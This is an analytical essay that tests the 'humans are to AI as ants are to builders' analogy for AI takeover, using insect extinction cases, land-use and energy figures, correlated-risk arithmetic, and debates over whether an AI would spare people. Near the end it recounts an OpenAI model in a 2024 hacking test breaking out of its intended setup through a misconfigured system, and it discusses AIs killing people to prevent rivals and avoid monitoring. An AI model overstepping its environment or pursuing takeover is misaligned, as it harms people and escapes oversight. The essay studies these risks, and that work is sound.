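The species reading fits most naturally, since humanity is a species, but it leaves humanity's fate open because insect species have fared so differently. Argentine ants have spread to several continents, most of Fiji's endemic ants are declining, and the Rocky Mountain locust is extinct. The writer Pueyo, replying to a reader of his newsletter, accepts this whole range, from an AI that wipes people out, as people do to other species every year, to one that lets them carry on as long as they don't bother it, "like squirrels or ants".

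It would help to know how common each outcome is. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes this point about Nick Bostrom's fable of sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their servant. The fable may describe AI correctly, but other pairs of species benefit each other, so the question is which relationship is more likely. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, tried to answer a similar question by collecting past events that might resemble an AI takeover or human extinction. He warns that choosing the events involves many judgment calls and doesn't recommend treating his estimates as the final word. An estimate for ants would be even harder to make, because nobody knows how many ant species people have driven extinct.

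The third reading compares humanity with all ants. In its favor, people live in almost as many kinds of places as the entire ant family, and in very different ways, while a single ant species often needs one kind of forest. But the ant family contains about 14,000 described species and would still exist if most of them disappeared, whereas humanity is only one species.

Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, noticed the same mismatch in a simple argument that ants can't be conscious. The argument is that ants are so numerous that, if they were conscious, you would expect to be one. Standish points out that this compares a whole family with one species. The human counterpart of the ant family is Hominidae, the great apes, which also includes chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. If every human died and a few gorillas survived, Hominidae would survive even though humanity was extinct.

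### Are ants doing fine?

The commenter who imagined ants designing human brains also wrote that "we haven't killed all the ants. We haven't even tried." People kill ants only when the ants are inconvenient, the commenter argued, and the claim that an AI would always kill everyone is unproven. People haven't killed off the ant family, but "we haven't even tried" isn't true of every species, since the US government tried very hard to kill all the fire ants in the South.

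In the comments on Katja Grace's essay *We don't trade with ants* at AI Impacts, one person wrote that ants were "actually doing just fine" and that human civilization had hardly threatened their existence. Another replied that nobody knows this, and quoted Patrick Schultheiss's admission that his team had no idea whether ant numbers were falling. The reply was right about ants, but it also relied on the flawed claim that 40% of insect species may go extinct.

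The first commenter then conceded that the claim came mostly from watching a yard in Northern Virginia, where the ants had seemed steady for 30 years. But one species could have replaced another there without changing the total, as in Florida's leaf litter. The commenter also quoted a chatbot that named two endangered ants, the "Lord Howe Island stick ant" and the "Christmas Island red crab ant", but these seem to be a stick insect and a crab.

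The next argument was that perhaps 500 to 5,000 species go extinct each year, while biologists find about 18,000 new ones. These numbers can't be compared this way, because a newly found species has usually existed for a very long time, and finding it doesn't replace one that has died out.

The second commenter's best reply holds even if new species do replace the old ones. If an AI civilization kept the total mass of living things on Earth about the same, but the species that did well were cockroaches or dogs, humanity would have lost nearly everything it cares about. This is a stronger objection than the lack of trend data, because even if better counts showed that ants as a whole are thriving, we still wouldn't know what happens to a particular species.

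The first commenter answered by asking why humans in particular should be the species that loses. People can live in many environments and change them, so an AI would be unlikely to crowd them out everywhere. The question is fair, and it makes the argument more useful by focusing on the features that help a species survive.

The same commenter also doubted that most extinctions are comparable to the end of humanity. Polar bears can breed with other bears, so some of their genes might survive their extinction, as Neanderthal genes survive in people today. The commenter compared this to the death of one human population, such as everyone with blue eyes. The argument may apply to some animals, but not to the locust if it was a separate species. The death of one human population would also be one of the worst crimes in history, so the comparison is less comforting than the commenter intended.

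### Where people are safer than ants and where they are more exposed

| Feature | One colony | One ant species | All ants | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of species | Part of one | 1 | About 14,000 described | 1 |
| Range | One site | One valley to several continents | Most of the world's land | Every continent |
| Population | 150,000 workers in an average Swiss wood ant nest | 1.4 trillion on average | 20 quadrillion | About 8 billion |
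| Speed of reproduction | Often a few years until it produces new queens | Fast when new colonies survive | Varies | About 25 to 30 years per generation |
| Shared infrastructure | The nest | Little between separate colonies | Almost none | Power, trade, medicine |
| Foresight and resistance | Can defend the nest | Colonies don't plan together | Species don't plan together | Can plan, hide and fight back |

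The population figures make ants look safer than they are, because most ants are workers that don't reproduce. If colonies averaged 1,000 workers (a number chosen only for illustration), the average species' 1.4 trillion ants would form 1.4 billion colonies, fewer than the number of people. A few very common species raise the average, so a typical species probably has far fewer colonies.

The best case that people are safe rests on their range, numbers and adaptability. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* how his team tried to find a way for AI to kill everyone. The team started from the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out, then looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change.

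Nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, because there aren't enough to irradiate all the farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would hear about it and isolate themselves, which ant colonies can't do when planes drop bait. The AI would have to find another way to kill those communities.

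The climate result is less reassuring. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would. That is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year.

Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary weapons or factories, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. If he is right, the dam analogy fails on its most important point, because Hawking's builder does not want to kill any ants.

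But his team studied three known threats, which didn't include Daniel Dewey's scenario of an AI that takes the Earth apart for solar panels. It's also doubtful that the greenhouse gas threat could only be deliberate, since an AI that ran most of the world's industry and didn't need a livable climate could release the gases as waste. It wouldn't have to hide this if nobody could stop it.

Speed of reproduction counts against people. Starting from 5,000 survivors and growing by 1% a year, humanity would need this long to get back to 8 billion:

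ln(8,000,000,000 / 5,000) / ln(1.01) ≈ 1,400 years

Fire ants increased their territory in the United States about a hundredfold between 1932 and 1959. At 1% a year, a hundredfold increase in the human population would take around 460 years. Territory and population are different measures, but the gap between 27 and 460 years is large enough that this hardly matters. Fire ants could recover between bait treatments, but human survivors would need an AI to leave them alone for centuries.

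Humanity's dependence on infrastructure is another weakness. If a flood kills every ant in a valley in Venezuela, the ants in Panama still have their food. But many people eat food grown on another continent and delivered with the help of fuel, electricity and banks. A commenter on Yudkowsky and Soares's book guessed that if machines took the richest energy sources, the modern economy would fail and 90% of people would starve.

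That would be the worst disaster in history, but about 800 million people would survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an AI that destroyed global institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors, because people are dispersed and don't all depend on infrastructure to the same degree. The paper treats the permanent collapse of civilization and the permanent loss of human control as separate outcomes, which need their own arguments.

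### Resistance can help or backfire

People can also bargain, which ants can't. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a selfish superintelligence that can either trade with people or steal from them. If people can run away, stealing reduces what the superintelligence can take later, so it has a reason to hold back. Even if they are trapped, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, and a patient superintelligence would then do better to pay them in advance. Without such options, people fare badly in the model. The model assumes that people make something the superintelligence wants, so we can infer little from it about a superintelligence that has found a substitute.

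The ability to organize exposes humans to a risk that ants don't face, because a whole country can surrender after losing a small share of its people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that Vermeer's team set too strict a test, since conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000. Once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction by any method and over any length of time.

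A commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately asked only about methods of extinction. Control leads to extinction only if the AI wants people dead or stops caring whether they live. But the example does show that a country can surrender, because it has a government and an army that follows its orders. The ant comparison hides this possibility. No fire ant colony could have surrendered on behalf of the others, so the USDA had to defeat them one mound at a time.

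People's ability to resist might even give an AI a reason to attack. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Ants have never given a builder a reason like this. However, an AI could stop people from building a rival without killing all of them. A few thousand survivors without chip factories would be no threat for a very long time.

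### A thousand colonies

Humanity's wide range counted as protection in the comparisons so far, but it protects less if a single event can kill people everywhere.

Suppose a species has 1,000 colonies and each has a 90% chance of destruction. If their fates are independent, meaning that what happens to one colony doesn't affect the chances of any other, the chance that all of them die is:

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

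If each of 1,000 colonies independently has a 90% chance of dying, the chance that they all die is negligible, and on average 100 survive. But if a single event decides the fate of all 1,000, the chance that they all die is 90%.

In both cases, each colony faces the same risk and an average of 900 colonies are destroyed. You therefore can't tell from the risk to one colony whether the species is safe.

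A small chance of a shared event is enough to change the result. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the colonies' fates are independent and a 1% chance that one event decides for all of them. The chance that they all die is then:

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴⁶ ≈ 0.9%

Nearly all of the risk comes from the unlikely case in which something links the colonies, so anyone who relies on the first calculation needs to be extremely confident that nothing does.

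Ecologists see this problem in species that live in scattered populations with a little movement between them. Fox and Vasseur (2013), in *Spatial synchrony and persistence in fragmented landscapes*, note that small populations are more likely to die out by chance, but having more independent populations lowers the risk to the species. The biologist Robert Desharnais explains that neighbors can recolonize a place after its population dies out, unless they all die out at once. That becomes more likely when their numbers rise and fall together. The locust's populations may have declined together, because farmers were settling its scattered refuges during the same few decades.

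### One agent acting everywhere

Human construction is fairly close to the independent case. The people who dammed the Caroní River at Guri didn't decide where Tesla would build its factory, and neither project made it more likely that someone would pave a particular meadow in Fiji. Thousands of builders with separate plans leave many ants alone. Nobody decides the fate of all ants at once, though the builders' effects are linked in some ways, such as through a warming climate and the ships that carry invasive ants.

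A single superintelligence acting worldwide would be much closer to the shared case. It would have one set of goals, so if those goals conflicted with people in one valley, they would probably conflict with people in the next valley too. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the risks to different cities as independent.

But a single decision to kill every group doesn't guarantee that every group dies. The USDA decided once to eradicate fire ants across the South, and many colonies survived. The chance of extinction is therefore the chance that the agent starts something deadly everywhere, multiplied by the chance that nobody escapes it. Whether one group escapes could still be partly independent of whether another does, because people in a mine, a submarine and a mountain village would not all be equally easy to reach.

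This independence is worth less if the agent can keep going. Suppose each of 1,000 groups of people has a 90% chance of dying in every round, independently of the other groups, and that they can't recover in between:

| Rounds | Chance that all 1,000 groups die |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 2 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 90% |

After four rounds, the result is about the same as if one event had decided for everyone. The last groups would probably be the hardest to reach, as the colonies along creeks were, so the true chances would be lower than the table shows. The table also depends on the agent having a reason to continue, which Hawking's builder lacks.

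Some people hope that distance could make human populations independent of one another again. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) suggests that if a misaligned AI destroyed one planet or outpost, people on others could survive and learn from the failure. It concedes that AI is advancing much faster than space travel. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) describes separation as protective only against specified mechanisms of harm. A settlement on Mars would be safe from a flood or a plague on Earth, but an AI could reach it by sending a message or a spacecraft.

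A refuge also has to exist before the disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe on Earth over the next century, spread evenly, and that an independent space colony takes 30 years to build and then has a 90% chance of surviving one. It would reduce the risk of extinction by:

1% × 70/100 × 0.9 = 0.63 percentage points

If the colony were ready today, the reduction would be 0.9 points. If the danger from AI comes mostly in the first 30 years, the colony would hardly help.

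There might also be many powerful AIs instead of one. That sounds more like the world of human builders, but the AIs might not behave independently. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of the same AI model answered forecasting questions. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always go wrong together. The standard formula for how many independent forecasters this is worth gives:

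10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

Using different models raised the figure only to 2.2. More capable models may be even more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

People with similar training also make similar mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had programmers write separate programs for the same task. For this reason, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Researchers later found the same problem in 48 programs written by AI.

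These experiments measure shared mistakes in forecasting, trading and programming. They don't test whether AIs would make the same choice about destroying a city, but they are still a good reason not to treat ten AIs as ten independent chances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even models that seem independent may share weaknesses.

Independence isn't always what you would want, though. If several AIs guard people against one another, people are safer when the guards don't all fail together. But if any one AI could kill everyone and the others couldn't stop it, independence makes things worse. With ten such AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of doing so, the total risk is:

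1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten would make the same choice, it is only 10%.

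## How shared resources and the scale of use decide the outcome

Even a single AI acting all over the world would endanger everyone only if it wanted people dead, or if it used up or spoiled something that people everywhere depend on. The insect cases are useful for judging the second possibility, because people took very different amounts of what each insect needed. Resource overlap is how much two kinds of agent need the same land, energy or materials. Scale of use is the share of a resource that the stronger agent takes.

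### Nine cases side by side

| Case | Did people intend harm? | Overlap of needs | Share of essential habitat taken | Refuge left? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colonies in the flooded valley at Guri | No | Complete, on that land | All of the nest site | None within reach | Almost all died |
| Fire ants in the United States | Yes | Low | Almost none | Most of the South | Spread |
| Screwworm in the United States | Yes | High, since it eats livestock | Almost none | Yes, further south | Eradicated by 1966, now back |
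| Rocky Mountain locust | Partly | High | Probably nearly all | Apparently not | Extinct |
| Argentine ants abroad | No | Low | Almost none | Not needed | Spread to several continents |
| Ants found only in Fiji | No | High in the lowlands | Unknown | Mountain forest | 79% of species declining |
| Relocated wood ants in Germany | No | Complete, on the building site | All of the nest site | Yes, a warden chose it | About eight in ten colonies stay |
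| Flying insects in German reserves | No | Low for land | Little inside the reserves | Yes, but a poor one | Biomass down by 76% |
| Managed honeybees | No | Low, because people feed them | Little | Hives | Colonies doubled |

If you predicted from intent alone that insects do badly when people mean them harm and well when they don't, you would be right in five of the nine cases, about as often as by flipping a coin. That total counts the screwworm and the locust as correct predictions.

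If you instead predicted trouble wherever people took most of what an insect needed and left it nowhere else to go, you would get six cases right. You would get a seventh right if people cleared much of the forest that Fiji's ants need, but the study of the ants' genomes didn't measure how much they cleared.

The count of seven out of nine overstates how well this explanation fits the evidence. Nobody mapped the locust's last refuges before they disappeared, so the entry "probably nearly all" is partly inferred from the locust's extinction. The table also leaves out the leaf-cutter ants on Guri's small islands, which multiplied for years after water had taken almost all the land around them, before their food ran out.

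Studies that measured habitat separately from the outcome provide better evidence, because their habitat figures weren't filled in after seeing which insects had died. In Fiji, the ants most sensitive to disturbance were generally the ones in decline, and in Outhwaite's data, insects on warmed farmland did much better with plenty of natural habitat nearby. Those comparisons do have other problems.

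Two cases don't fit the outcomes that resource overlap and scale of use would predict. People took nothing the screwworm needed, but it still vanished from the country for decades because someone who wanted it gone had found a method that worked. Intent can therefore decide the outcome when the means exist. The insects in German reserves declined even though they kept their land. If pesticides or a changing climate caused the decline, people were using up the clean and predictable conditions that the insects needed.

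It seems right to count air, water and temperature as shared resources, and doing so lets the explanation cover cases it would otherwise miss. But almost any decline would then involve some shared resource, so the wider definition is useful only if you say beforehand which conditions matter and how much change would be too much.

### How much land and plant growth people take

Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025), in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*, mapped how people use 131.6 million square kilometers of land. They also estimated how much plant growth people take. Plants make new growth from sunlight, and nearly every animal on land ultimately lives on it. The team estimated how much would grow if nobody used the land, then added what people harvest to what they prevent from growing:

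growth taken = harvest + growth lost by changing the land

In 2020 this came to 10.3 + 1.4 = 11.7 billion metric tons of carbon, out of a potential 62.3 billion, or 19%.

| Land use in 2020 | Million km² | Share of land | Share of potential growth taken there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing | 47.1 | 36% | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 15% | 11% |
| Cropland | 15.7 | 12% | 68% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 1.2% | 83% |
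| Wilderness | 47.3 | 36% | 0% |
| All land | 131.6 | 100% | 19% |

The figure for built-up land comes from the paper's tonnages, which are based on the assumption that parks and gardens leave a sixth of the growth in place. (The paper's summary gives 20%, apparently by mistake.) The zero for wilderness is also an assumption.

FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) puts farmland at 48 million square kilometers in 2023, less than the table's 62.8 million for cropland and grazing. Much of the difference is rough grazing and open woodland that Matej's team added to the official totals.

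Reservoirs cover very little of the world's land. Lehner, Beames and colleagues (2024) mapped 35,295 reservoirs in *The Global Dam Watch database of river barrier and reservoir information*. Artificial water surfaces in the database cover 304,600 square kilometers, equal to about 0.2% of the world's land area.

The people who made the analogy famous chose some of the smallest human uses of land. Hawking's example is a dam, Musk's is a road and Yudkowsky's is a skyscraper. Reservoirs, roads and buildings together cover about 1.4% of the world's land, an eighth as much as cropland, so it would be very surprising if construction had wiped out the ants.

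Ants are still everywhere, as one reply to the analogy points out, but humans leave about four fifths of the planet's plant growth. *Human appropriation of net primary production as driver of change* treats the rest as available to other organisms. The survival of ants is therefore good evidence about what happens when a stronger party takes a fifth of a shared resource, but poor evidence about what happens when it takes nearly everything.

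The Rocky Mountain locust died out while people were still using a small share of the world's plant growth. In 1910, when the locust was already gone, people took only 13% of potential plant growth, according to *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013). The locust depended on a few river valleys, and a global percentage can't show how much of those valleys people had taken.

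### More output from each acre

Krausmann and colleagues put the share of plant growth taken in 2005 at 25%, nearly double the figure for 1910. (It isn't safe to compare this with the 19% for 2020 and conclude that people now take less. The older study also counted plants lost in fires that people cause, while the newer one uses a lower estimate of what cattle eat.)

Over the same 95 years, the world economy grew about 17-fold. People took 2.5 kilograms of carbon in plant growth per inflation-adjusted dollar of output in 1910 and 0.3 kilograms in 2005. Crop yields rose, and coal and oil replaced firewood and draft animals. Before 1950, Austria used 15 to 20% of its farmland and harvest to feed working animals.

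This record gives some support to the view that a more capable agent will compete less with weaker ones. Humans got much richer partly by moving to fuels that ants don't use. Farmland shrank by about 2% between 2001 and 2023, according to the FAO.

Total human use of plant growth still doubled, because the economy grew faster than efficiency improved, and burning fossil fuels, which ants don't use, has warmed the places where ants live. The shift could also reverse. Krausmann and colleagues expected the human share of plant growth to reach only 27 to 29% by 2050 if past trends continued, but 44% if the world turned to plants for a large part of its energy.

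### Nine doublings

The scale of use can also change quickly. Suppose a new use of land, such as solar panels for an AI's computers, starts out as large as all the world's reservoirs and grows by 33% a year. In 2025 a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people often argue about AI risk, gave that rate as a minimum for a superintelligent economy, without deriving it. The area then doubles every:

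ln 2 / ln 1.33 ≈ 2.4 years

and after nine doublings it reaches:

0.2% × 2⁹ ≈ 102%

| Doublings | Years | Share of land |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 7 | 1.6% |
| 6 | 15 | 13% |
| 8 | 19 | 51% |
| 9 | 22 | All of it |

After 15 years the panels cover about as much land as crops do today, and people are still everywhere. Half the land is still free after 19 years, but the panels cover the rest in the next two and a half years.

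This assumes that the growth continues and keeps needing land, and there are good reasons to doubt both. Growth usually slows when something runs short. At 3% a year, roughly the rate of the world economy over the twentieth century, nine doublings would take 211 years. And if each unit of output needed less land every year, total land use might not grow. To cancel out 33% growth, land per unit of output would have to fall by 25% a year, far faster than the plant growth people took per dollar, which fell by about 2% a year between 1910 and 2005. A superintelligence might manage that, or it might put its panels in space.

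Energy could become a problem for people even if the AI took no more land. People use about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. That is trivial next to the 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight that Earth absorbs. But if energy use grew by 33% a year, the waste heat would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight after 14 years and 10% after 22. A planet loses heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, and Earth's average is about 288 kelvin, so the second figure means a warming of roughly:

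288 × (1.10^¼ − 1) ≈ 7°C

That leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, which would make it hotter.

An AI that wanted this much energy would therefore have a strong reason to move its computers off the planet, where it could spread them out and radiate the heat away. This is one of the better arguments that it would leave Earth alone, as long as it didn't want the sunlight that Earth depends on.

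### Would an AI want the same things?

Soares thinks an AI with no interest in people would take energy from both asteroids and the living world. Asked why it wouldn't just mine asteroids, since the living world contains so little energy compared with the rest of the universe, he answers that it doesn't have to choose, and that plants and animals are worth collecting if they contain more energy than it takes to collect them.

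He recalls, from a calculation he made years ago, that burning everything alive on a square meter gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight there. If that is right, burning every living thing on Earth would yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, once. An AI that had surrounded the sun with collectors would get the same amount in less than a thousandth of a second, because Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light. Living things might therefore be worth burning to an AI in its first hurried weeks on Earth, but later they would be worth almost nothing as fuel.

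The stronger half of his argument is about the sun. A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that captures a star's entire output. If an AI built one around the sun without leaving a gap for Earth, Earth would freeze, even if the AI wanted nothing on it. *On Eating the Sun* adds that the sun is worth taking apart for its matter. It contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the physical limit on how fast a computer can calculate rises with its mass and energy.

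A reader who disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's book argued on LessWrong that this reasoning makes the AI too much like us. A vastly more capable being might run on resources that people don't use, just as a solar panel makes little difference to most ants. The reader added that leaving a thing alone takes less effort than replacing it, and questioned why a superintelligence would pull down houses for their bricks.

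Someone else asked what those other resources would be. The candidates were geothermal power, black holes and unknown physics, but nobody can say whether unknown physics contains anything useful. The same commenter pointed out that stronger energy sources have tended to do more damage to their surroundings, as drilling for oil does compared with chopping wood.

Another reply was that people leave anthills alone mainly because there isn't much they can do with them. Solar panels could go on anthills, but there are cheaper places to put them. Better technology makes more things worth taking, and an agent that could sort matter atom by atom could use an anthill for its carbon and silicon. The commenter calculated that at 33% annual growth, the economy would be worth a dollar for every atom in the solar system in under 300 years. The solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so starting from today's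 world economy it would take closer to 350 years, but the difference hardly weakens the argument.

Technology can make more kinds of resources useful to an agent, but the original critic argued that it can also help the agent find exactly what it needs and ignore the rest. Uranium had little value until people learned to split its atoms, while tractors freed the land that had fed horses. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much the agent wants in total, because an agent that always wants more will eventually use the second-best sources too.

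The most useful point in that discussion was that people and ants share some needs. People keep forests partly because they need what forests provide, and places where people can live usually suit ants too. Machines, however, could do without oxygen, and toxic rain might not harm them.

Needing the same resource can hurt or help the weaker party, depending on whether using the resource leaves less of it. If both parties need the same valley, the stronger one takes it, but if both need breathable air, the stronger one has a reason to keep it clean, and the weaker one benefits too. Ants have always had this protection because people need air as well. Humans might not get the same protection from machines, so an AI with entirely different needs could be more dangerous than one that needed food.

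### What it would cost to spare people

Many people who worry about AI still doubt that it would kill everyone, because it would give up so little by sparing people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Because galaxies drift out of reach over billions of years, this delay would reduce the resources the AI could eventually use by less than a billionth. Even leaving Earth's environment intact would probably take less than a billionth of those resources, and storing people as digital copies might take a trillionth.

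A commenter on Soares's essay worked out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People already spend much more than that on things they barely care about, such as protecting the environment or honoring gods they don't believe in. On this view, even a tiny preference for keeping people around would be enough for an AI to spare them.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, written in 2024, agrees that the price is low and denies that this helps. The price is the fraction of the sun's light that falls on Earth. Light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the sun, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ meters, and Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ meters:

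π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The French businessman Bernard Arnault then had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is $77. Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would never miss it, and an AI would also need some other reason to give up an amount it would never miss.

People objected that Arnault does give money away, perhaps $100 million so far. They also pointed out that he can't give $77 to everyone, because that would cost more than $600 billion, whereas sunlight has to be spared for only one Earth. One commenter preferred a comparison in which a rich man takes over your small company and you ask him to keep paying you the $77 a year you used to live on, which plenty of billionaires would probably agree to.

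These are good objections to the choice of billionaire, but they don't apply to the narrower claim that a mind with no interest in an outcome won't give up even a little for it. Yudkowsky says the comparison is meant only to make that claim. He adds that if an AI did care, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone's body could be kept going with 800 billion watts, which is a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

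He also doubts that people could buy the sunlight, because an AI could probably get whatever they offered more cheaply elsewhere. *Resources for Chapter 5*, the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

So both sides accept that sparing people is cheap and that complete indifference would still be fatal. They disagree about whether an AI would be completely indifferent. Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive at about 85%. The motive might come from its training, or from a deal with some other civilization that wanted humans to survive. There is then a 20% chance that the motive isn't enough:

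0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 70%

These are guesses, and the notes are labelled low-effort. One reader who followed the same reasoning put the chance of even a little care at no more than 10 to 15%.

Ants are informative about the 20%. Moving a garden ant nest before laying a patio might take half an hour, and many people who lay patios would say they mildly prefer not to kill things, but hardly anyone moves the nest. A real preference can be too weak to make anyone act. The notes allow that AIs, too, might care slightly about people and never act on it. They might also be in a hurry, or in a race with other AIs in which a month's delay would lose them far more than a billionth.

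An AI with only a very small motive to spare people might also boil the oceans and keep some humans in a shelter. This wouldn't count as extinction, because the species would survive. Redwood Research estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill half of all people on average.

### Whether an AI would ever have enough

Most of these arguments depend on the AI continuing to expand. If it stopped at a few power stations, it would use few resources, and its needs would overlap little with those of humans.

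Yudkowsky gives two reasons not to expect an AI to be content. The first is that companies wouldn't sell a contented AI. If a lab built one that wandered into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the lab would consider it a failure and build another. The second is that training an AI to solve hard problems also teaches it to persist. His example is o1, an OpenAI model that took a hacking test in 2024. The computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer.

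The model showed impressive persistence in working around an obstacle to get one answer, but nothing in the story suggests that it would have kept going after that. Whether an AI stops depends on its goal. It could work relentlessly to print a file and still stop once the file is printed, but a goal like "make as much money as possible" has no point at which it is complete.

The argument about companies is stronger because it doesn't depend on every AI being greedy. Suppose 99 AIs out of 100 stop growing at some modest size and one keeps doubling. Unless the others hold it back, it will soon use most of the resources, and how much it uses will determine what is left for people. Humans show a milder version of this. Plenty of people would be happy with a hut and a garden, yet humanity farms more than a third of the land.

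### A motive that ants don't supply

An AI might also kill people on purpose, rather than as a side effect, to stop them from building a rival. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them, because clever people would try to get around any monitoring.

One commenter answered that the AI should worry more about its own successors, since it would be far better than humans at building a rival. Another argued that several superintelligent guards for every person on Earth wouldn't need much more energy than the people themselves do, and that the AI would already have such guards everywhere else. If so, removing a rival is a weak motive for an AI that is already in complete control.

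Redwood Research expects more deaths if the AIs that take over are relatively weak, because they would find it harder to win, or to stay in power, with billions of people still alive. A weak AI would resemble the officials who fought the fire ants more than Hawking's engineer. It would want to eliminate its opponents but have limited means to do so, and it might still be at risk from any it missed.
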